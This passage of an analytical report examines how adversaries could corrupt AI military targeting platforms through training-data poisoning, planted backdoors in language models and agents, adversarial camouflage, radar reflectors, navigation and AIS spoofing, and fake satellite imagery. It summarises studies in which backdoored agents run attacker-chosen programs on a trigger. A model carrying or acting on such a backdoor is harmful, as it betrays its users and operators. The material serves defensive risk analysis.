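*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), the INSS study discussed earlier, distinguishes a poisoner's aim from the method used to alter the data. The crudest aim is general degradation, in which the attacker fills the training set with junk until the classifier constantly confuses launchers and trucks. This is comparatively easy to do, but it violates the accuracy condition above, so an ordinary test should reveal it, and the damage is lost time and trust.

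Attackers can mislabel training data to serve any aim. In one of Hershkovitz's examples, drone pictures of enemy vehicles are labeled "civilian truck", and the model learns to under-report threats. Anyone who rechecks a sample of the pictures can spot this. A more careful attacker keeps every label correct and slightly alters the pictures, so a person checking labels against pictures finds nothing wrong.

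In a targeted error, the model fails on one chosen kind of input and works on everything else. Suppose pictures of launchers in snow make up one in 200 of the test set and the classifier misclassifies all of them. Its accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, which would probably not cause alarm. Hershkovitz describes a targeted error aimed at people, in which a model that looks for online radicalisation scores well overall but keeps marking one minority's posts as high-risk.

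A backdoor doesn't affect the model's answers even on the snow pictures, so the test score stays the same unless the testers happen to include pictures with crosses. An attacker can plant one trigger that makes the model label everything a truck, or several triggers that each cause a different mistake.

### Poisoning at the scale of the web

People were manipulating shared sources before language models existed. Hershkovitz lists link farms built to fool search engines and long editing campaigns on Wikipedia. Developers have since begun to train models on the web more or less wholesale. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out a weakness in large public image collections, which are often just lists of web addresses. Some of the domain names lapse, and whoever buys them can serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards, while the list itself stays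 the same. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million.

Experiments on language models at the time usually let the attacker control a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, and an attacker would have to supply even more for larger models trained on more data. On that assumption, the threat of poisoning seemed likely to shrink as models grew.

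### The 250-document study

In October 2025 a joint team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption and found that it did not hold. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a given computing budget, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

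The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. To measure success, the team compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 test passages. Perplexity is high when text looks improbable, and a rise of 50 already means the text is visibly damaged.

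Models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200 when their data included 250 poisoned documents, but none did so reliably with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model acquired the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents as the smallest, even though it had read more than 20 times as much clean text.

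In the team's other experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, the team taught a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German on cue. In another, they used fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model to a purpose, to teach a version of Meta's Llama to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Results were similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service.

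For a targeting platform, though, gibberish is among the least worrying outputs, because the operator would notice it at once. A fluent summary that leaves out the launcher would be more dangerous, and nobody in this study tried to plant a backdoor that produces one. Anthropic says in its account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviour, and that earlier researchers found backdoors that produce insecure code or break safety rules harder to plant than ones that produce gibberish. The experiments also stopped at 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, although ExecutiveGov, in an article promoting a defence conference, states the result for a model "of any size". The team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on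 clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The team also put the poison into the training set themselves. Anthropic argues that getting material into the set was always the attacker's main difficulty, since an attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

### What researchers have added in 2026

Two groups have since tried to plant backdoors that do more harm than making a model produce gibberish, and both needed more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was an instruction to download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

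In one version, the trigger was an odd string of characters that an attacker would have to put in front of the agent. In the other, it was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which the victim's own request would supply. Over 32 attempts per request, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of requests with the file-path trigger and 10.5% of those with the odd string. On a single attempt, the figures were about 51% and 2%. Planted behaviour can therefore survive later safety training. Without a trigger, the agent almost never issued the command, and after the first round of training it scored 58.5% on standard tests, against 58.3% for a clean model.

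The ordinary trigger seems the more important finding for military users. Reports that pass through a platform are full of names of places, units and ships. If one of those could serve as a trigger, an enemy would not have to slip anything into the platform on the day. (Nobody has published a test of that.)

But 0.1% of this training text was about 500,000 documents. In the five runs where Hu and colleagues used only 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never appeared. With 2,500, the largest model responded to the odd string on 1.4% of requests. The success rates were also erratic. The same 50,000 documents produced a rate of 20.8% in a medium-sized model and 0.8% in the largest one, which was trained on more clean text. Each of these results came from a single run, so they can't confirm or refute the idea that a constant number of documents is enough to instil harmful behaviour. They do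 show that the figure of 250 doesn't apply to every backdoor.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a cleaner test, which used poisoned fine-tuning data to try to make a model with 4 billion parameters secretly call an outside tool. Across 161 runs, the number of poisoned examples ranged from 25 to 3,181. No backdoor took hold below 750 examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but it took several times as many as for gibberish. If poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the hidden behaviour starts to appear without the trigger, which makes the attack easier to notice.

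#### Does the material get in?

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a third-party web page would end up in a training set. They simulated the process on saved pages to avoid spamming real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text. Standard filters for language and quality then let through 5.5% of those. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts, or roughly one in 750, would succeed.

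At that rate, 250 poisoned documents would take about 190,000 attempts, which is within the range of automated spam. The half-million documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would take about 385 million. An attacker who owns websites doesn't need to search for comment sections but still has to get past the filters. When Graf and colleagues had a program rewrite the web text, as some developers now do, the gibberish poison disappeared, but about two thirds of the planted false claims came through.

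Fine-tuning on clean data can remove most of the effect of planted false claims. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. Larger models lost more of the effect than small ones, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues saw with their backdoor. Perhaps fine-tuning changes how a model answers comparison questions in general, but does not change its response to a trigger that is absent from the clean data.

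Deliberately false data is already in the material that models learn from, though states did not put it there. Some opponents of AI companies run services that feed false text and code to the programs that collect web pages. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets, and one page in FineWeb, a finished training set. Two thirds of the code samples from one service contained errors, yet 93.6% of them passed a public filtering process, nearly the rate for genuine code. One page is a very small amount. It shows that false data can reach a finished training set, but gives little indication of how much a determined government could insert.

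### Five routes into a military platform

#### Public web text

An enemy needs only web access to target a commercial language model through its training text. The Pentagon uses such models well beyond Maven. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, in its first five months. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes agreements with seven companies in May to put their models on classified networks (DefenseScoop counts eight).

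What data the companies collect and how they filter it is less clear, and Graf and colleagues caution that the companies' practice may differ from the public methods they tested. They also note that poisoned text can more easily saturate a language with little text on the web. That could matter to intelligence work, which may involve a language that few people outside the enemy's territory write. However, the enemy has poor control over the result, because a poisoned page can also reach its own side's models and because the companies train their models further before the Pentagon receives them.

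#### Commercial satellite imagery

To corrupt purchased data, an attacker needs access to the supplier's archive or to the files on their way to the customer. Hershkovitz warns that an organisation may buy corrupted data without knowing it, and that one compromised supplier can pass the same corruption to many customers. He also identifies public image sets as a risk, because developers often start from a model that someone else has trained on them, and their own model can inherit whatever it learned. He gives a hypothetical example of a satellite-image model that identifies any ship with a certain painted symbol as friendly.

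An enemy can also get a picture into the archive by arranging what the satellite photographs. This is inexpensive, but the enemy doesn't control how the picture is labelled. If the enemy paints crosses on real trucks, the labellers will correctly write "truck", and the model might learn to associate crosses with that label. But the cross adds little information, because the truck's shape is already enough to identify it. Arranging the scene is therefore a weak way to plant a backdoor on its own, as long as the labels are correct.

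#### Outside labellers

A labeller can supply the wrong answer directly, so an enemy needs only to recruit one or get an agent hired. Souly and colleagues note that companies often gather fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. They add that researchers have done much less work on how practical this is than on how practical web poisoning is.

Infiltrators can corrupt fewer labels if several people label each picture. Suppose an enemy controls five of a firm's 100 labellers. If one person labels each picture, the five would decide about 5,000 labels in a set of 100,000. If three people chosen at random label each picture and the firm uses the majority label, at least two of the five would have to be assigned the same picture, which would happen for about 0.6% of pictures, or nearly 600. They would also have to agree beforehand which pictures to mislabel. Six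 hundred is close to the number at which *SilentCall*'s backdoors began to appear, though a threshold for a language model may not apply to pictures.

#### Classified fine-tuning data

To alter a classified training file, an enemy needs a cleared insider or an intruder on a classified network. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that, with this access, a thousand poisoned examples could be enough, and adding more clean data does not weaken their effect. This is consistent with Major Conti's preference, in Articles of War, for human agents over hackers.

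There will be more training data to protect. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified material in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and only cleared company staff could access it. Before this plan, models could read classified data but did not learn from it. The Pentagon intends to try the method on unclassified data first.

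Classification protects surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, but some of the information in them comes from the enemy. An enemy officer who knows that someone is listening can lie on the radio, and the classified transcript will accurately record the lie. Planting a backdoor this way would take hundreds of consistent lies that analysts believed and filed. Giving a model a general bias, such as a tendency to underrate one unit, might take less precision.

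#### Retraining on data gathered in battle

Models go out of date in a war as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage, so militaries have good reason to retrain them on recent pictures. The enemy can influence those pictures without any access to the system, because it controls the scene they show.

This is also where the labels are least reliable. Suppose analysts confirm 1,000 launchers in a month, but 200 of them are plywood decoys that nobody recognised. The next version of the classifier trains on 200 pictures of decoys labelled "launcher" and gets better at finding decoys. If it then finds decoys more readily than well-hidden launchers, decoys will make up a larger share of next month's confirmed launchers. Photographs of the wreckage might expose the decoys, but someone would have to correct the labels before the next round of training. If the rapid updates that Hegseth wants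 include retraining on combat data, they leave less time for such corrections.

Hershkovitz treats continual updating and human feedback as general routes by which poisoned data could reach a model, but notes that such attacks on deployed language models remain largely theoretical. Armies have long used staged decoys, and one that uses them only for their immediate effect would still poison the retraining data. Poisoning through decoys therefore looks more likely than any method that depends on a recruited engineer, although it is better suited to degrading a model than to planting a precise backdoor.

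### An attacker who cannot see the result

With most of these routes, the attacker does not know how the developer trains the model, cannot watch the training, and may never find out whether the poisoning worked. A military planner would therefore be reluctant to build an operation on them.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without knowing how the model is built or trained. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design, the clean data or the later training, and who could only add documents at random positions, and the backdoor still worked. Such an attacker can also test the attack in advance. Training their largest model on web text took four and a half days on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which any government interested in such an attack could afford, and Graf and colleagues note that an adversary can run the publicly released filters on planted text.

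The attacker's bigger problem is being unable to confirm success. In three runs of Hu and colleagues' medium-sized model, with the same dose of poison but different random seeds, success rates ranged from 24% to 84%. In *SilentCall*, the outcome near the threshold also depended on the seed, and even the developer had no warning from its own measure of training error. An outside attacker has less information than the developer. Public models are a partial exception because anyone with an account can type in the trigger and see what happens, but the version on a classified network may behave differently after further training.

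This uncertainty affects what an attacker can use poisoning for. A launcher crew that relies on the cross on its roof instead of a camouflage net will lose the launcher if the backdoor never took hold, so a sensible crew uses both and treats the backdoor as extra protection. An enemy who only wants to make a platform less reliable can tolerate the uncertainty, since it loses little when an attempt on the open web fails and can keep trying for years. Battle also gives the attacker some evidence. An army that sees missiles keep hitting its plywood decoy launchers knows that something is wrong with the other side's targeting, even if it can't tell whether the fault lies with the model or with the people who approve the strikes.

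## Can an enemy deceive the sensors and commercial feeds?

A plywood launcher succeeds as a decoy as soon as it draws a missile, even if its picture never enters a training set. The army that builds it doesn't need a password or a recruited engineer, because the platform will record the staged scene as it appears. An army can also transmit false radio signals. A receiver picks up whatever anyone transmits, and a false position report arrives in the same format as a true one.

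Enemies who cannot get into a classified network can therefore still feed false data to a platform. The evidence for this kind of deception is also much stronger than the evidence for poisoning, because armies in Ukraine and the Gulf are using it now. Its effect depends on what the sensor measures, how far away the sensor is and whether another sensor is watching the same place.

### Decoys and camouflage

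A decoy only has to reproduce the few features that a sensor can measure from its position. For a camera high above, those may be an outline and a shadow. To fool a thermal camera, the decoy must also be warm, and to fool a radar, it must return a strong echo.

Iran deployed many decoys in the spring of 2026, including dummy missile launchers, and American analysts were unsure how many of the launchers hit were real. This account comes from the Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence*, which summarizes a New York Times report of 3 April. If a platform classifies such decoys as real launchers, its users waste missiles on them and then undercount the launchers that remain. Suppose an enemy starts with 200 real launchers, and 40 of the first 100 targets destroyed are dummies. A platform that counts every hit as a real launcher will show 100 remaining when there are 140.

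Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that medium-quality decoys can work even against an opponent with excellent surveillance, because jamming, threats to satellites and limited processing power reduce how closely that opponent can look. Ukraine uses inflatable decoy launchers. UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* points out that even a drone operator who rightly suspects a decoy has to spend time deciding whether the target is real.

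Some decoys are meant to make defenders misjudge which targets matter most. Russia has begun fitting mock air-to-air missiles to its Shahed attack drones, a few of which have carried real missiles since late 2025. In Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronics expert, says every interceptor unit will try to destroy such an important-looking target. Software that ranks threats would probably rank it near the top for the same reason. An earlier Russian scheme, Operation False Target, mixed armed drones with unarmed ones that looked identical on radar. By November 2024, the unarmed ones made up more than half the drones sent against Ukraine, according to an Associated Press investigation covered in Ukrinform's *AP*.

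The type of sensor limits what a decoy can do. In March 2026 social media users claimed that Israel had bombed aircraft that were only painted on the ground in Iran, but these paintings may never have existed. Experts cited in NDTV's *हेलीकॉप्टर की पेंटिंग, गुब्बारे वाले टैंक* thought that ordinary paint could hardly have produced the heat and shadow visible in the Israeli video. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reports that a satellite picture that seemed to support a similar claim was a fake with gibberish coordinates.

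Camouflage can make it harder for a model to identify and locate military vehicles. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. They measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines naming the vehicle correctly with drawing the box in the right place. It scored 86.6 on ordinary pictures and 56.8 on 303 real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. Branches and netting lowered the score most because they break up the vehicle's outline.

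Stein and colleagues then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. But the score on multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering that rarely appears in the training data of general image generators, fell from 75.4 to 70.9. It rose to 76.5 only after the team tuned the generator on 14 pairs of pictures. A defender can therefore recover much of the loss, but may first need photographs of the covering the enemy uses.

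These pictures were taken close up from the ground, so the detector's main difficulty was telling one vehicle from another. In drone or satellite images, the problem may be finding the vehicle at all, which the scores barely measure. The team also tested only one detector.

### Patterns aimed at image models

Camouflage and decoys deceived people long before image models existed. In the First World War, the British painted ships in "dazzle" patterns so that submarine commanders would misjudge the ships' course and distance. It is still unclear whether the paint worked. According to the Admiralty's 1918 figures, quoted in Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026), dazzle ships were attacked on 1.47% of sailings and plain ships on 1.12%. Of the ships hit by torpedoes, 43% of the dazzle ships sank, compared with 54% of the plain ones.

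In June 2026 Russian trucks in occupied Ukraine appeared with black-and-white stripes meant to confuse the models that help Ukrainian drones search for targets. A person can easily see a striped truck on a country road, but Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL in *Zebra Trucks* that the paint makes the trucks unlike anything in the model's training pictures. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, calls this weakness "brittleness", meaning that a model often depends on very specific features and may fail when something unexpected covers them.

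Schuyler Moore, then technology chief of US Central Command, which uses Maven, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Russia had been putting tyres on its bombers' wings since 2023.

Nobody has published figures on how well the stripes work. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* notes that the stripes may not affect infrared cameras, and that the Ukrainians could train a model to detect them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Humphreys expects each design to work only briefly, though retraining would take thousands of pictures and the Russians could then repaint. A second, swirling design appeared within days of the first.

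If developers loosen a detector enough that no paint scheme can fool it, it will probably mistake more civilian vehicles for military ones. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not extend the category to school buses.

Human review offers limited protection against these patterns because people using Maven check the boxes that the model has drawn. A reviewer may notice that a boxed decoy is plywood, but a truck that the model has missed has no box to check. To find it, someone would have to search the raw image, which is the work that Project Maven was set up to reduce.

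#### Printed patterns seen from above

Stripes are chosen by guessing what will confuse a model. Someone who has a copy of the model can do better by using a program to adjust a pattern step by step until the model's confidence is as low as possible. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested such patterns on a detector that finds cars from above. They compared a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car.

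When the patterns were pasted digitally into existing pictures, the strips worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 85.5% on average, against 72.6% for the roof sheet. Outdoors, the roof sheet did better. In pictures from about 40 metres up, it reduced confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while the strips reduced it to 43% in one test and 75% in another. Woo and Lee suggest this is because the sheet moves with the car and stays visible, whereas the strips depend on exact placement. In drone pictures from about 60 metres, the roof sheet reduced confidence to 21%, 51% and 75% of its normal level in three tests with different cars and lighting.

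These differences could decide whether a target appears on the map. If the detector is normally 90% confident and the platform draws a box only at 50% or above, a sheet that leaves a fifth of the confidence reduces it to 18% and the car disappears, while a sheet that leaves three quarters reduces it to about 68% and the box stays.

The results have several limitations. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector, which was an old design, and the outdoor tests used only three cars. The table of outdoor results also credits a 2022 study, so those measurements may be several years old. Much of the damage did not require an optimised pattern. In the pasted pictures, a random roof pattern lowered the detector's precision score from 56.2 to 20.0, compared with 6.0 for the optimised one. Simulated bad weather alone lowered the score on clean pictures to 34.2.

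Distance severely limits this method. In a satellite picture where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, the roof sheet would fill only about four pixels by three, and its fine pattern would blur into a few patches of colour. An enemy would need a much larger pattern to fool a satellite this way.

#### Radar pictures

Radar satellites use synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from the echoes of microwave pulses that penetrate cloud and paint. A corner reflector, made of metal plates at right angles, sends a pulse straight back and appears as a bright spot. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated four reflectors on and around a military vehicle and used a program to choose their positions. The model then misidentified the vehicle in 69.1% of views from different angles. With the reflectors in random positions, it did so only 7.4% of the time, so the added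 bright spots alone do not explain the effect.

Eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%, and three lowered it to 40.7%. The patterns had mixed success on other models. But Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on this kind of radar. Their simulation left out radar shadows and echoes bouncing between vehicle and reflector. A crew would also have to place every reflector precisely and adjust it whenever the vehicle moved.

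If the method works outdoors, it could be harder for people to catch than zebra stripes. Most people find radar images difficult to read, so they depend more on the model to interpret them, and the enemy has less need to make the deception look natural.

### False navigation signals

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of faint signals from several satellites. A jammer blocks reception of those signals with stronger ones, and the receiver loses its position. A spoofer transmits imitations with altered timing, so the receiver calculates a wrong position without any sign of trouble. Spoofing is worse than jamming for a decision-support platform because a false position is harder to notice than a missing one.

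In March 2026, tracking data falsely showed ships off the coast of the United Arab Emirates sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the tracking company MarineTraffic exposed the false tracks by comparing them with the ships' reported headings. A naval information centre counted more than 600 disruptions of satellite navigation in the region in 24 hours. The problem persisted into November, when *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) described jamming that affected up to 1,000 ships a day. Companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

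Some of this interference may not come from the enemy. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* cites analysts who say the Emirates and Qatar could be sources, as well as Iran. Gulf states have reason to interfere because Iran's drones navigate by satellite, according to Al Jazeera's *مسارات وهمية للسفن نحو مضيق هرمز*. A friendly country defending itself could therefore unintentionally feed false positions to an American platform.

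Crude spoofing is easy to notice. Pole Star Global's *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield* gives the company's count of 231 ships with suspicious positions out of 3,396, including a tanker that seemed to travel at 102 knots towards the border between Iran and Iraq. A patient spoofer could avoid such obvious errors by moving a ship's reported position at a plausible speed. If a tanker at anchor appears to leave at 12 knots, its reported position will be wrong by 60 nautical miles after five hours.

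Spoofing also has a local effect, because the false signal has to reach the receiver and overpower the real one. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are far harder to imitate. But most ships on a commander's map are civilian, and Al Jazeera reports that many of these carry receivers less advanced than those in a modern phone.

### False position reports

A ship can also broadcast false information about itself. Large ships transmit their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which sailors use to avoid collisions. Commercial companies collect these broadcasts and sell maps based on them. AIS does not verify who is transmitting, so anyone with suitable equipment can broadcast a position for a ship that is elsewhere or does not exist.

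On 22 November 2026, a signal for an Iranian supertanker named *Khat Shekan* ("Line Breaker") appeared on MarineTraffic and some other tracking platforms. By the next day the ship seemed to have passed the American blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz, which no Iranian tanker had done since the United States reimposed it in July. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that the ship had no International Maritime Organization number and no earlier voyages, and that several other tracking services did not show it. MarineTraffic concluded that the signal was false. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that satellite pictures showed no vessel making the journey.

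Analysts suspected that Tehran was sending a message, but nobody has proved who transmitted the signal. The signal could have had serious consequences because President Trump was threatening around the same time to sink any Iranian ship that tried to break the blockade.

The checks worked quickly because the deception was so ambitious. A loaded supertanker is over 300 metres long and has a history that can be traced. A real tanker that broadcasts another ship's identity is much harder to catch. Tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil often did this before the war, some using the names of demolished ships. A satellite picture of such a ship correctly shows that a tanker is there, but it may also seem to confirm the false name.

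Ships can switch AIS off. Sharma (2026) points out in *Dark Transits in Hormuz* that a tanker that does so removes only the easiest public means of identifying it and remains exposed to radar and satellites.

Aircraft broadcast their positions through a similar system, ADS-B, which doesn't verify the sender either. Aircraft move too fast for satellite photographs to be much help in checking those positions, so radar has to be used instead. The recent documented cases from the Gulf involve ships.

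### Altered and invented satellite pictures

An enemy who cannot stage a scene can fake a satellite picture of one. Early in the US-Iran war, the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Researchers found that the second was an AI-altered Google Earth image from 2025 of a base in Bahrain, with a row of cars in exactly the same places as in the original. But proving that a picture is false does not prove that the event never happened. Genuine pictures from the satellite company Planet Labs did show damage to the American system, according to a Financial Times analysis described in Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*.

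Fake satellite images are becoming easier to make. Journalists and open-source analysts feared a flood of them when Google added AI to its satellite images in July 2026 (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google adds AI to satellite images, raising fears of deepfakes*). A careless forger leaves clues such as odd angles and nonsensical coordinates, and some generators add an invisible watermark. A competent state service would remove the obvious clues and could use a generator without a watermark.

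There is no documented case of a fake image entering a military platform through a satellite company. A military customer that buys images directly from the operator is much harder to deceive than a reader of social media, because a forger would have to break into the operator's system or tamper with the delivery. The danger is greater when material passes through several intermediaries. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* describes how photographs of the war that were very likely AI-generated reached Der Spiegel and other German newsrooms through two picture agencies. A photographer admitted passing on images from a platform of Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling them. The pictures looked trustworthy because they came from ordinary commercial suppliers.

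Checks for fakes can also disappear when they are most needed. In March, Planet Labs extended its delay on detailed images of the region from four days to two weeks, and its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, withheld images of American and allied bases. The restrictions may have denied Iran useful intelligence, but they also left independent analysts with less evidence for exposing fakes. These analysts' work may be fed into the platforms as open-source reporting.

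### Three reports from one source

Any of these deceptions has to survive data fusion. Fusion can expose a lie, but it can also make one much more convincing, as when counting one repeated report as two raised the chance of launchers in the wood from 9% to 50%. With more reports, it helps to work with odds. If one site in 100 is hostile, the odds before any report arrives are 1 to 99. Each report then multiplies the odds by a factor L:

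L = Pr(report | site is hostile) ÷ Pr(report | site is harmless)

If L is 10, as it was for the reports about the wood, three reports bring the odds to 1,000 to 99. That is a probability of about 91%, which a commander might well act on.

The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. Suppose all three come from a single spoofed feed. A tracking map shows a vessel, an analyst's note mentions it, and a news article quotes the map. The second and third reports would have appeared whether the first was right or wrong, so each has a factor of 1, and the probability stays at the 9% that one report justifies. It would be lower still if the platform had reason to suspect the feed. The *Khat Shekan* could have led to this mistake, because the tracking platforms that displayed it all relayed a broadcast that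 anyone could have faked.

Real reports often fall somewhere between independence and mere repetition. Suppose a hostile site always produces every report, and a harmless one produces each report by chance 10% of the time, which gives L = 10. Now add a 1% chance that the enemy has staged a deception at a harmless site that triggers all the reports at once. With n reports, the combined factor becomes

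L(n) = 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ)

| Number of reports | All independent | All copies of one | Independent except for a 1% chance of a common deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% | 34% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% | 48% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 9% | 50% |

In the last column, the combined factor can never exceed 100, however many reports arrive, because a common deception would produce all of them. Going from three reports to ten raises the probability by only about two percentage points. Knowing where reports come from therefore helps more than collecting more of them. If the platform's owners could reduce the chance of a common deception from 1% to 0.1%, three reports would raise the probability to about 83%.

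Counting copies as independent reports can also cause a correct warning to be missed. Suppose a satellite would show a real tanker 19 times out of 20, but the picture is empty. That divides the odds that the tanker is real by 20. If the software has treated the three reports as copies of one broadcast, its estimate falls from 9% to about 0.5%, and nobody pursues the ship. If it has counted the broadcast three times, its estimate falls from 91% to about 34%, which could still look like a serious lead.

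### When varied sensors help

Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, an Australian Defence Department publication, recommends combining independent sensors of different types so that an attack on one channel doesn't disable the whole system. This is the best answer to most of the deceptions above. Stripes that confuse a colour camera don't change the heat a truck gives off, and a false broadcast creates no radar echo. To fool all the sensors, the enemy has to build a decoy that matches a launcher's appearance, heat and radar reflection, which makes it expensive and slow to move. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) likewise tells the red team, which plays the attacker, to consider effects on several sensors.

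Checking one sensor against another exposes a deception only if the same trick doesn't fool both. Three satellites with ordinary cameras will all photograph the same wooden decoy launcher, and two tracking companies with their own receivers will both record the same false broadcast. Even different kinds of sensor lose some independence if one directs another. When a drone is sent to check a radar contact, its operator already expects to find a launcher and may interpret an unclear picture as one.

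The enemy's chance of success also depends on how the platform handles disagreement between sensors. Suppose the enemy has a 30% chance of fooling each of three sensors, independently of the others. If the platform lists a target only when all three agree, a decoy will be accepted 2.7% of the time. But the enemy can hide a real launcher by fooling just one sensor, which works about 66% of the time. If one sensor is enough to list a target, a decoy succeeds about 66% of the time and hiding a launcher 2.7%. A two-out-of-three rule gives about 22% for each. Adding sensors makes an error harder to cause only if the rule guards against that error, and a commander who fears striking civilians will choose a different rule from one who fears missing a launcher.

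An enemy can also reduce the number of usable sensors before deceiving the ones that remain. In the Gulf, the European Union's maritime security centre advised ships to rely on radar and sight because satellite navigation was unreliable, but it also warned that the disruption had affected radar and communications. Cloud also blocks cameras, and a satellite passes only at certain times. In the example of the launchers in the wood, news that they are about to move may leave the analyst a few minutes to decide. A radar satellite due in three hours would be too late to help, and an enemy who knows its schedule can put out the decoys just after it has passed.

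## Can an enemy mislead the language models through text?

Platforms such as Maven take in text as well as pictures and signals, and writing a false report is easier than building a plywood decoy launcher. The text can come from intercepted conversations, unit reports, files that users upload, and open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news sites and social media. A language model condenses the text into a few lines, and the analyst who reads them may never open the original documents.

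### How a model answers from documents

A language model's training can't include this morning's events, so the platform has to find the relevant documents and paste them into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the usual method. A program called an encoder turns each stored text T into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar vectors. The question Q gets a vector too, and the software gives each text a score:

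S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts, and Sim measures how close two vectors are. The software gives the model the k texts with the highest scores, often only a few, along with the question and the developer's instructions.

The score measures whether a text matches the question, not whether it is true, so a false report about launchers in the wood can score as well as an accurate one. An enemy could also bypass the search by leaving a document for soldiers to capture, if an analyst then uploads it to Maven Threads and asks about it.

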